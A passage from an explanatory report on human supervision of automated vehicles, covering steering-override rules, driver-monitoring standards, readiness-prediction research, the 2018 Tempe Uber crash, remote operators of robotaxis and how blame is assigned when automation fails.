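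The legal limit on the force needed to override the steering is 50 newtons. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is about 9.5 newton metres, nearly four times the torque at which Euro NCAP gives full marks and almost 50 times the threshold in the Delft simulator. Euro NCAP gives none of its 20 points for co-operative steering to a car that needs 5 newton metres or more. The measurement methods differ, but a car can clearly meet the legal limit and still be hard to correct.

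In addition to the manual, manufacturers must also provide free information that a non-technical reader can understand. It must cover the driver's responsibilities, the system's capabilities, limits and modes, how to override it and what its signals mean. A rule like this could have brought Ford's 65 mph limit to drivers' attention, but the regulation does not apply in the United States. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction that such rules cannot guarantee that drivers read or understand the material. Unlike China's GB 47955-2026, the regulation does not require drivers to complete any training.

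Later amendments let the car do more. GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a first series that allows manoeuvres the system starts itself and driving without requests to hold the wheel. A second series followed this year, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that, during the negotiations, Norway's representative welcomed the second series' stricter driver monitoring but warned that the new freedoms may bring assistance too close to automated driving. The warning applies to mode awareness as much as to law, because a driver whose car overtakes by itself while her hands rest in her lap has little to remind her that she is still responsible for watching.

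### Taking the driver out

Some of these objections point towards removing the human fallback altogether. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council argues that people are notoriously unsuited to supervising machines, and that asking them to do so for long periods and then step in within a split second is "a recipe for disaster". A camera can check that a driver is looking ahead but not that she is thinking about the road. The Volvo drivers who watched themselves hit an obstacle support that point. The council asks for independent crash investigation and an EU road safety agency, not for cars without drivers. But if people cannot do the task well, better displays and lighter steering make it only slightly easier, and the consistent solution is to stop assigning it to them.

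In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving and amended about 90 older regulations to also cover vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Its manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring the system's performance on the road.

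Calvert and colleagues stress that the theory of meaningful human control does not require anyone to operate the vehicle directly, so the responsible person could be a designer or work in a control centre. A few drivers in take-over experiments respond very slowly, which also makes it hard to defend a design that needs everyone to respond within five seconds.

The main objection to removing the driver is that even a poor fallback prevents some crashes. In the earlier invented example, the relaxed driver still caught half of the hazards that the better system missed, so removing that driver would double the crashes. Removing the driver makes sense only after the system has improved by more than the driver was contributing. Evidence that drivers are bad supervisors isn't enough to justify removing them, because it doesn't show how good the automation is.

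Evidence from other kinds of transport suggests that automation there also tends to shift human problems rather than remove them. Calvert and colleagues cite research that puts the accident rate of unmanned aircraft at about 100 times that of piloted general aircraft, and they name badly designed controls and displays as the main cause. The two groups of aircraft differ in many other ways, so the figure does not measure the value of having a pilot on board, but it does suggest that operators on the ground need a good interface at least as much as pilots do. A review of 100 shipping accidents found that ships without a crew would probably run aground less often, but groundings and fires would have worse consequences because nobody would be there to deal with them.

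The case for removing the driver is therefore strongest for a vehicle that stays within a narrow domain and has been shown to handle everything there, including its own failures. A privately owned car that leaves the domain on most trips still needs someone who can drive it. BlueCruise is much further from meeting this standard. On Interstate 10 it could not detect a stationary car in its lane, so it depended on the driver to notice it.

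## Adjusting the system to the individual driver

A car that still relies on a driver can adjust to that driver. A sleepy driver could get an earlier collision warning than an alert one, and someone who needs five seconds to put away a tablet could get more notice before taking over than someone who needs two. The car first has to measure something about the driver and use it to estimate attention or readiness, and either step can go wrong.

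### What the car measures

The simplest method of detecting drowsiness needs no camera. A drowsy driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car wanders more within its lane. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) lists both signs and requires the car to warn the driver at level 8 of a nine-point sleepiness scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". But with lane centring on, the system makes most of the steering corrections, so they reveal little about the driver.

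A camera still works when the car is steering. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which drivers turn their heads, from "lizard" movements, in which only their eyes move. Software that follows only the head will miss a lizard's glance at a phone. The protocol defines these states:

| State | Sign |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
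| Repeated short distraction | Looks away adding up to 10 seconds within 30 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or not back on the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning |

After the San Antonio crash, the NTSB asked Ford to add up drivers' short looks away from the road. The EU's distraction rules, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), require less. The car must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at lower speeds. The area that counts as "down" starts 30 degrees below eye level and by default excludes the windows, so a driver could stare out of the side window without setting off the required warning. In March 2026, a UN forum adopted a regulation based on these rules,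 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new type-approval regulation* (2026).

Researchers also record heart rate, skin conductance, breathing and brain activity, which can change while a driver looks the same. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these measures in a simulator study. Each participant had to take over for a pedestrian and for a crash ahead, sometimes while holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The type of hazard affected the take-overs most. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while the extra tasks had smaller effects on vehicle control. Neither task required drivers to look at or hold anything, so the result doesn't show that using a phone is harmless. It does suggest that a system could measure the driver's state perfectly and still miss much of what makes a take-over hard.

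### A model that judges readiness

*Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) describes a program that classifies a driver as "ready" or "not ready" to take over. Three cameras film the driver from the front, from the side and over the shoulder. The program uses 16 frames from each camera, covering the last 1.6 seconds, because a driver becomes ready over time, by looking up, sitting straight and reaching for the wheel.

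It processes the video in two ways. In one, a neural network already trained on other video turns each camera's frames into sets of 256 numbers, and a further layer weights the three views relative to one another. In the other, separate programs extract features that a person could name: three angles for the head, 34 coordinates for the body's joints, and eight for boxes drawn around the two hands. A network with a form of memory then tracks how these features change from frame to frame. The last stage combines both results to produce the final output. The most accurate version takes 62 milliseconds per output, or about 16 outputs a second.

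Rezaei and Azarmi trained and tested the program on 1,620 short videos of 30 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds, 540 from each camera. These were its scores on the test videos:

| Information used | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Head angles | 43.2% |
| Hand positions | 69.3% |
| Body posture | 71.1% |
| Head, hands and body | 86.9% |
| Video processed directly | 88.0% |
| Everything | 95.1% |

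They also split all the videos into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. In that test the best version was right 95.4% of the time. (The abstract gives an accuracy of 95.8%, which matches the precision in this test.)

The first test was easier than it looks. About half of the 1,222 training videos showed ready drivers, so by subtraction only about 41 of the 398 test videos did. A program that always answered "not ready" would have scored about 90%. The five-part test is more convincing, because the same program would score only about 60% there. Rezaei and Azarmi don't say whether they kept each driver's videos together when they split the data. Neither 1,222 nor 398 is divisible by three, so different camera views of the same moment may also have ended up on both sides of the split. Either kind of overlap would make the test easier than assessing a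 new driver.

A more basic problem is that the program's accuracy is only its agreement with two expert reviewers, who watched the videos and judged whether each driver looked ready. Accuracy could be high even if the reviewers were poor judges of who would take over well. For example, they might well have judged that the Volvo drivers who watched themselves hit a rubbish bag were ready.

Predicting the take-over itself is harder. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) compared models that predicted how close drivers came to a collision. Adding measures of drivers' situation awareness or spare capacity did not significantly improve a model that already included their lasting characteristics, such as lifetime mileage.

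### What the car changes

The mildest response is to warn or brake slightly earlier, a change the driver may never notice. To earn Euro NCAP's points for intervention, a car must give its collision warning or start emergency braking at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one, and must switch to this setting within a second of the driver looking away. At 50 km/h, a car covers 2.8 metres in 200 milliseconds. If it brakes at 8 m/s², starting that much earlier can turn a collision at 24 km/h into a stop just short of the obstacle.

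The same link can reduce the number of warnings. Lane support may stay silent while the driver is attentive and become active when she looks away. Volvo and Polestar already adjust their assistance to the driver's apparent concentration, according to TechRadar's *Sick of annoying car safety warning systems?*. A manufacturer may also let a driver turn off distraction warnings for the rest of a journey by acknowledging the first one, provided that the car still intervenes.

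The driver's state can also determine which functions are available. Under UN Regulation 171, published on EUR-Lex, a Level 2 system may start only if it can monitor the driver's engagement. If it temporarily loses track of where she is looking, it must not take the car out of its lane. If it can confirm that she is watching the road, it may delay asking her to put her hands on the wheel by up to five seconds. For Level 3, the UN rules reproduced by MarkLines require the car's own screens to stop showing films or emails as soon as the system asks the driver to take over.

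If the driver does not respond, the system's last resort is to stop the car. Euro NCAP rewards cars that can steer and slow themselves to a safe stop, or at least to below 10 km/h. Regulation 171 requires a similar function, and a system that can change lanes on a motorway must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane during the stop.

### False alarms and missed detections

Drowsiness warnings have been compulsory in new EU cars since July 2024, as Rezaei and Azarmi note. In the manufacturer's tests, a system passes if it detects more than 40% of drowsy episodes on average, or 35% in open-road tests. The European Commission tells manufacturers to minimise errors but sets no numerical limit on false alarms.

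Suppose drivers make 1,000 long motorway trips and become dangerously drowsy on 10 of them. A manufacturer could choose between two settings (all the figures are invented except the 40%).

| | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy trips with a warning | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Alert trips with a false alarm | 20 of 990 | 99 of 990 |
| Warnings that are correct | 4 of 24 (17%) | 8 of 107 (7%) |

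The sensitive setting catches twice as many drowsy drivers, but 93% of its warnings are false alarms. EU rules allow drivers to mute the warnings until they next start the car. If half of drivers muted the sensitive setting and nobody muted the less sensitive one, each would warn four drowsy drivers, but the sensitive setting would still give more than twice as many false alarms.

The balance also depends on what the car does next. Suppose a readiness estimator is right 95% of the time, and that 900 of 1,000 drivers are ready when the car needs to hand over control. It will wrongly reject 45 ready drivers and accept 5 who aren't ready. If the car stops on the motorway for everyone it rejects, 45 of its 140 stops will be needless, and each could cause a rear-end crash. If it only slows down and repeats the request, the same 45 errors will do little harm. A car can therefore make its collision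 warning more sensitive after a one-second glance, but should require much stronger evidence before it stops.

### Time budgets that vary

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, Delft, 2025) describes how a car could give slower drivers more notice. In a simulator, 57 people aged 18 to 72 each took back control nine times at 100 km/h, with different amounts of traffic and different memory tasks. Each time, they had 7 seconds before reaching a collision ahead. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic people braked harder, came closer to other vehicles and were less satisfied with their own performance.

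After each take-over, participants said how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than 7 seconds. On average, they preferred about 6.1 seconds plus 0.86 seconds for every second they had taken to respond. Liang and colleagues used this to develop a rule in which the car predicts the driver's take-over time and adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The average difference between the time given and the time participants wanted was 13% smaller with this rule than with a fixed 7 seconds.

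That is a weak test. People wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed budget would probably also have fitted better, and Liang and colleagues did not compare their rule with one. The rule can also, oddly, give less time to a driver who is predicted to need more. A driver with a predicted take-over time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4.

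Liang and colleagues also report that people performed best with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds. Every budget was 7 seconds, so these were the drivers who responded within 1 to 2 seconds. Their better performance doesn't prove that slower drivers would improve if the car gave them more time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the experiment had an adaptive budget.

Liang and colleagues cite a study by Li and others that offered drivers buffers of 3 to 6 seconds. Every take-over succeeded, and participants liked 4 seconds best. In another study, which used two-stage warnings, people preferred 7 seconds between the stages, and at 9 seconds they paid more attention to their other task. A longer budget also requires the car to detect the problem from farther away. At 100 km/h, it must detect an obstacle from 260 metres away to give the driver 9.35 seconds, compared with 194 metres for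 7 seconds. An adaptive budget is therefore more useful for a mapped motorway exit than for a car that cuts in.

### Age, disability and experience

Age is a poor basis for setting a time budget, since most take-over experiments have found little or no difference between age groups, although few included the oldest drivers. Basing the budget on each driver's predicted take-over time would give a slow 75-year-old more notice without treating every 75-year-old as slow. Sex is also a poor basis, because the studies that Schnebelen and colleagues review found conflicting results on whether men or women take over faster.

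The driver-monitoring camera must work for all drivers before the car can adapt to individual ones. Euro NCAP requires monitoring to work for drivers aged 16 to 80, of all skin tones, and with eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. If very dark sunglasses stop the camera from working, the car must tell the driver within ten seconds. The EU's spot check for distraction warnings is easier, because the test driver has no glasses, hat or beard unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise. Many older drivers wear glasses, so a car could pass that check without being tested on anyone who wears them.

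Euro NCAP's list of driver characteristics doesn't include disability, though it can affect both the measurement and the warning. A drooping eyelid could look like drowsiness, and someone who brakes with a hand lever can't keep both hands on the wheel. Both the EU rules and Euro NCAP accept a distraction warning that combines a light with a sound. A deaf driver who is looking at her lap may miss that warning, but she would feel a vibrating seat. A setting that the driver chooses once may be enough to adapt the car here, without any estimation.

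Novices take over about as quickly as experienced drivers, but less well. A car that predicts only how quickly drivers take over would therefore give novices no extra time. It would also have to predict how well they take over, and the abilities that matter may depend on what the driver was doing. Schnebelen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which drivers busy with another task kept the car steadier if they were good at switching between tasks. Among drivers with nothing else to do, those with better working memory did better.

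People who have used automation for years probably respond to requests sooner but tend to relax on easy roads, so an earlier attention warning on those roads may help them most.

### The attempt to use personality

The Delft group behind the matching principle also considered adapting cars to personality, using the "Big Five" traits that psychologists measure by questionnaire: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In a preliminary study of 103 people, extraverts tended to report more experience with automated driving, and the results gave some support to the stereotype of the rich, older man who loves technology.

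A second questionnaire asked 120 people about their trust in automated driving. Highly conscientious women and women with ordinary levels of neuroticism tended to report high trust, but overall, trust varied little with personality. Patterns in subgroups like these easily arise by chance. If researchers test five traits separately in men and women, for example, they have about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result even when personality makes no difference.

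The group then planned a large simulator study of how personality affects workload and the quality of take-overs. The pandemic prevented it, so the lead researchers instead ran two studies, each with one of themselves as the only participant. They found that a measure of heart rate variability could track workload during a take-over, that lane keeping improved over 81 repetitions, and that the experimental set-up could distinguish levels of urgency. These studies were useful preparation, but a study of one person can't compare personalities. The project therefore produced no evidence that a car should treat an extravert differently from an introvert, and the researchers call personalised systems "still open for debate".

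### Objections to a car that adapts

A car that changes its behaviour is harder to learn. If its lane support intervenes one day but not the next, the driver may not realise that it intervened because she had glanced at the radio. The best solution is to adapt the timing of warnings and braking but keep the controls and modes the same. Under Euro NCAP's protocol, the car can return to its normal settings a second or two after a distracted driver looks back at the road, so it behaves much the same every day for an attentive driver. She could still be surprised if she has come to rely on a lane warning that works only while she is looking elsewhere.

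Monitoring also keeps a camera on the driver's face during every trip. The European Commission forbids distraction warning systems to identify the driver. They may continuously record and keep only the data they need to work, and must do so within a closed system. This protects privacy but limits adaptation, because a car that can't identify the driver can't match her to a record of how she took over last month. The driver could instead choose a stored profile, as many already do for seat positions, or the car could adapt only to what it detects on the current trip.

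Cameras can't measure a driver's understanding. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, states that no current technology can detect whether someone's mind is on driving. Monitoring is still worthwhile because looking away from the road is dangerous whatever the driver is thinking. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Monitoring becomes dangerous when a car treats eyes on the road as proof of attention and withdraws help. A system that stopped warning drivers who appeared attentive might not have warned the Volvo drivers who let their car drift out of its lane.

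Finally, extra support may weaken the skill it replaces, especially in a novice. The risk is smaller when the car intervenes only during lapses in attention, because the driver still performs the task herself whenever she is paying attention. Permanent support is more worrying. A manufacturer could reduce it as she improves, or allow hands-free driving only after she has driven a certain distance by hand. Either approach would require a reliable measure of her skill, which neither a camera nor a personality questionnaire provides.

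## Safety drivers and remote operators

Companies that test or run automated vehicles employ people to do the work that isn't automated. An employer can select these people, train them for weeks, limit their hours and film them on duty, none of which a carmaker can do with a private owner. If supervision depended mainly on selection and training, these professionals should be good at it.

Safety drivers and remote operators do four jobs. A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test vehicle, watches the road and the automation, and takes over when necessary. A remote assistant sends guidance to a vehicle that cannot proceed on its own, for example by suggesting a path around a blocked lane, while the automation keeps driving. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle over a data link. A fleet supervisor monitors several vehicles and decides which need help.

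| Role | Know-how | Know-that | What an ordinary licence leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Noticing when the automation acts late or oddly; emergency braking and steering | What the current software cannot detect or classify | Watching for hours without driving |
| Remote assistant | Reading an unfamiliar scene from camera pictures | Local traffic rules; what the vehicle does with advice | Judging a street without having driven up to it |
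| Remote driver | Steering by video, with a delay and no sense of motion | How long the delay is; what happens if the link fails | Driving from outside the vehicle |
| Fleet supervisor | Dividing attention; ranking problems by urgency | Where each vehicle is and what backup it has | Looking after more than one vehicle |

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigation report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a safety driver with far more preparation than car owners get. Her three-week training covered vehicle handling and the system's limits. Uber's programme included a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for jaywalking pedestrians. Trainees had to pass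 a written test and a driving test, then spend a week with a mentor. She had since completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode and earned a performance award. The NTSB concluded that her licence, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash.

Uber asked her to watch the road and the automation with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. She also had to log unusual events on a tablet. When she joined, a second employee in the passenger seat did the logging on a laptop. Uber merged the two jobs about five months before the crash because the new tablet made logging simpler and using one operator per car let it run more cars.

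Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On her first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road where the crash happened 23 minutes later. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and still prevent the crash.

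The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the car did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before it. During that interval, the software switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's course taught operators to look out for them.

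With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second to avoid braking violently for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. Uber was relying on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but it had designed the car not to alert the operator when one began.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was on, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. The standard car would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before the impact, and its automatic braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 of the 20. At 44 mph, full braking on that road stops the car in about 21 metres, so the warning would have left the operator roughly 1.4 seconds to look up and start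 braking. That is little time for someone absorbed in a television show, but the warning she actually got came 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was less than four metres away.

A camera filmed the operator on every shift, but Uber's managers seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, of whom nine received more training and nine lost their jobs. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak oversight and its failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors.

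When Uber resumed testing that December, at no more than 25 mph, it expanded the training but changed the job much more. It put a second person back in the car and limited each person to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system chimed and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also left the Volvo safety systems on, and its software no longer delayed braking.

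Of these changes, shorter shifts would have done little in Tempe, because the operator was only 39 minutes into the drive and seems to have been looking at her phone before she left the depot. A second person probably would have helped, since few people would stream a television show beside a colleague. If two people each look away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both are looking away about 12% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because each may rely on the other to watch.

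### What robotaxi and truck companies disclosed

Vehicles with nobody at the wheel rely on remote staff. In February and March 2026, Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox described these staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) compares the companies' answers and adds figures from follow-up questions.

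| Company | Where the staff work | Training described | Working time | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Courses, shadowing, assisted practice | 12-hour shifts | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Multi-day "bootcamp", simulation, supervised work with live vehicles | 6 h 55 min active | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | About 60 days, including a closed course | Not given | 300 ms to the agent, 80 back |
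| Nuro | United States | "Structured qualification programs" | Not given | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Classroom, behind the wheel, simulated cases | 7.5 h active | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Certification for each type of request, renewed every six months | Typically 9-hour shifts | 150 ms in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Follows California's rules and SAE guidance | Not given | 333 ms at worst |

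All seven companies say their remote operators normally advise the automation, which can reject the advice. Two of them also let staff move a car more directly. Tesla lets its operators drive a stuck car as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained agents move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, though as of February nobody had used it outside training.

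In their letters, the companies wrote much more about screening and training than about results. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and removes an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. May Mobility turns badly handled cases into simulations for later training. But no company published an error rate, and all seven refused to say how often their vehicles request help. Waymo judges agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them some reason to answer before they are sure.

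Motional reported that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, and that better software has since cut that share to about 6%. Software takes over the routine questions first, as Bainbridge's argument would predict, so agents probably spend a growing share of their time on problems the engineers have not solved.

### What distance takes away

A remote driver cannot feel the car brake or the tyres lose grip, and sees only what the cameras show. The Tempe investigation gives a rough idea of how much a camera can miss. In recordings from two forward-facing cameras, the woman becomes visible about two seconds before impact. When police returned at the same time of night, an officer driving slowly towards a colleague with a bicycle could see the colleague from 637 feet (194 metres), which is nearly ten seconds away at 44 mph. This comparison exaggerates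 the difference because the officer knew where to look, but investigators at the scene also found visibility considerably better than the video suggested. Cameras have improved since 2018, although remote drivers still depend on them.

Delay takes away more time, and it counts twice, because the picture has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back. With Motional's figures the round trip takes 380 milliseconds. A car covers 1.7 metres in that time at 10 mph and 7.6 metres at 45 mph, before adding the operator's own reaction time. (Motional does not use remote driving, so its figures serve only as an illustration.)

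Delay also disrupts steering, because a remote driver sees the effect of each correction late. She may steer further because nothing seems to have happened, then find that she has steered too far. She can slow down, or make a small movement and wait, but neither helps in an emergency. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites work by Neumeier and others (2019) suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office adds that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance.

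The limit on delay is probably much less strict for remote assistance. Markey's office criticises Waymo for the longer delay to its agents in the Philippines, but the extra 100 milliseconds is a small part of an exchange that takes several seconds, most of which the agent spends looking at the scene and choosing an answer. The greater difficulty is that the assistant has no memory of the road. A driver who takes over in a Level 3 car may recall the lorry she passed a minute ago, but an assistant has to work out the whole situation after being called, although the vehicle is often stationary during this time.

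Good tools shorten this step. Zoox shows its staff what the car's sensors detect and what the car plans to do, and Motional's cars send a proposed plan for approval. However, someone who has approved hundreds of good plans may check the next one less carefully, a problem also seen in partial automation.

The companies say that a vehicle will reject dangerous advice, but it can do this more reliably for some mistakes than for others. If a remote assistant suggests a path that would hit a cyclist the sensors have detected, the car can reject it. But a car may have requested help because it could not interpret the scene, and then it has little basis for recognising bad advice. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

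### How many vehicles per person

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The agents wait in a pool and answer requests as they come in, though the ratio would be alarming if they had to watch the cars.

Waymo would not disclose how much help its cars get, but its figures also imply an upper limit. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars make over 400,000 trips in that time. That allows less than 1.8 minutes of agent time per trip, and the average time spent helping must be lower because agents also wait between requests. The cars therefore do nearly all of their driving without advice, though they could still be getting a few seconds of it on every trip.

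Average figures are a poor guide to how remote staff would cope with a surge in requests. If a power cut put out the traffic lights across a city and 700 cars requested help at once, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request would need five minutes to answer them all. The last cars would wait four and a half minutes for an agent, perhaps in the middle of a junction. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and will take robotaxis out of service, call in more people or move sessions to another centre.

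Watching several vehicles continuously is a different task, and one person can handle far fewer vehicles this way. A supervisor who looks at ten video feeds in turn, for three seconds each, leaves every vehicle unwatched for 27 seconds at a time. In the Tempe crash, only 5.6 seconds passed between first detection and impact. A fleet supervisor can deal with a car that has stopped in the wrong place or is heading towards a flooded street, but cannot be relied on to catch a sudden failure that triggers no alert.

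### Who may do these jobs

California's new rules treat the jobs separately. They date from 28 April 2026 and are the most significant revision since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The text itself, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, sets these conditions:

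| | Test driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Held for three years | Held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | Same | No condition |
| State permit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training | The system's limits, taught behind the wheel; recovering from hazardous situations | The system, the tools and when to escalate; certification for each task | Same subjects; certification for each type of request |

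A companion regulation from the California DMV applies the same requirements for remote staff to vehicles in commercial service. Certification by task is a sensible form of matching, because an agent who can judge whether a car's interior is clean may not be able to guide it past a fire engine. But the manufacturer writes the course, sets the pass mark and certifies its own people. The state receives an outline of the training, along with average and maximum delays as part of the company's safety case. The qualification rules set no maximum delay and no limit on vehicles per person, and they don't require anyone to measure how well a test driver keeps watching after an hour without incident.

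The rule for assistants requires a valid licence but doesn't say which country must have issued it. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, though Waymo trains them in American road rules and keeps the most complex cases for staff in the United States. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence doesn't prove that its holder knows American law. The objection is fair for knowledge of the rules, such as the duty to stop for a school bus, but a test of American traffic law would address it as well as an American licence would. A licence also certifies driving skill, which an adviser needs less. Motional employs a few agents who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability.

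Germany's road traffic law has provided since 2021 for a "technical supervisor", who can deactivate a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a comparable technician's qualification, as well as manufacturer training and a driving licence. An engineer should understand better than most people why a sensor fails, but a degree is little evidence of how quickly someone can read a street scene. Germany regulates remote driving separately and has allowed it on a trial basis since December 2025. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on the company, providing for licensed operators to oversee journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving, and leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

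The United States has no federal standard for remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for a bill covering their location, qualifications and connection delays.

### Whether professionals solve the problem

Selection and training help with some parts of the work. A company can refuse to hire people with dangerous driving records, teach drivers the limits of its software, and have them practice emergency braking on a closed course. Remote drivers also need to practice steering with a delay, which they don't learn from ordinary driving.

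Knowledge and practice help much less with sustained watching. The Tempe operator had both, but neither helped while she was looking at her phone. One crash can't show how often trained operators lapse, but Uber found 18 phone violations with very few checks, which suggests that she was not a rare exception. That fits the Dutch driving examiners' account of how demanding monitoring is.

An employer's main advantage over a carmaker is that it can arrange the work. It can put two people in the car, ban phones from the room, enforce breaks and check the recordings the same day. These measures reduce lapses if the company uses them. Uber had the cameras and the phone ban before the crash, but having them in place did not prevent it.

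With remote assistance, nobody has to watch an uneventful road. The vehicle requests help, and a person on standby responds. But this only works if the vehicle can detect that it needs help. In the Tempe crash, the software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for even the best-trained assistant to read the scene and reply.

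## Responsibility when drivers lack skill or knowledge

The operator in the Tempe crash is the only person convicted over it. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed what she knew about the car against Uber's decision not to have it alert her when an emergency began.

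### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples included the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447.

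The idea is that the person gets the blame and that they could have done little to prevent the harm. There is some evidence for the first claim. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, cite three studies which found that drivers of partially automated cars often get a disproportionate share of the blame for collisions, even when the system's limits left them little chance to respond. They also cite Banks and others, who consider it ethically questionable to blame drivers for failures that stem from the design of Level 2 and Level 3 systems.

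The Tempe case fits the first claim better than the second. Attention fades in anyone who watches an uneventful road, but the operator had chosen to stream a television show. Uber's decisions made her lapse more dangerous but did not force it on her. The Volvo drivers who watched themselves hit an obstacle come closer to Elish's description. If the obstacle had been a person, a prosecutor could truthfully have said that the drivers had a clear view and had learned beforehand that the car would not react.

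In 2012, Flemisch and others proposed a rule that would prevent such cases: a person's ability, authority and responsibility should match. Nobody should have authority that they lack the ability to use, or be responsible for something they have no authority over. A Level 2 driver has the authority to brake or steer at any moment and is responsible for the whole drive. After an hour on a quiet motorway, her ability may be much lower than when she set off, but her responsibility is the same. Designers can try to keep her ability up, or lawmakers can reduce her responsibility. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reduces responsibility in cars authorised as self-driving, where the person in charge does not commit an offence through the way the car drives itself.

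### A score for tracing

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, developed the Delft group's method for judging whether anyone meets the tracing condition. Their "evaluation cascade" uses a six-point scale with a maximum of 5. An assessor scores each agent, such as the driver, the designer or the automation itself, on four aspects:

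1. exerting operational control, meaning the actual steering and braking
2. the involvement of a human
3. understanding the system and being able to use it
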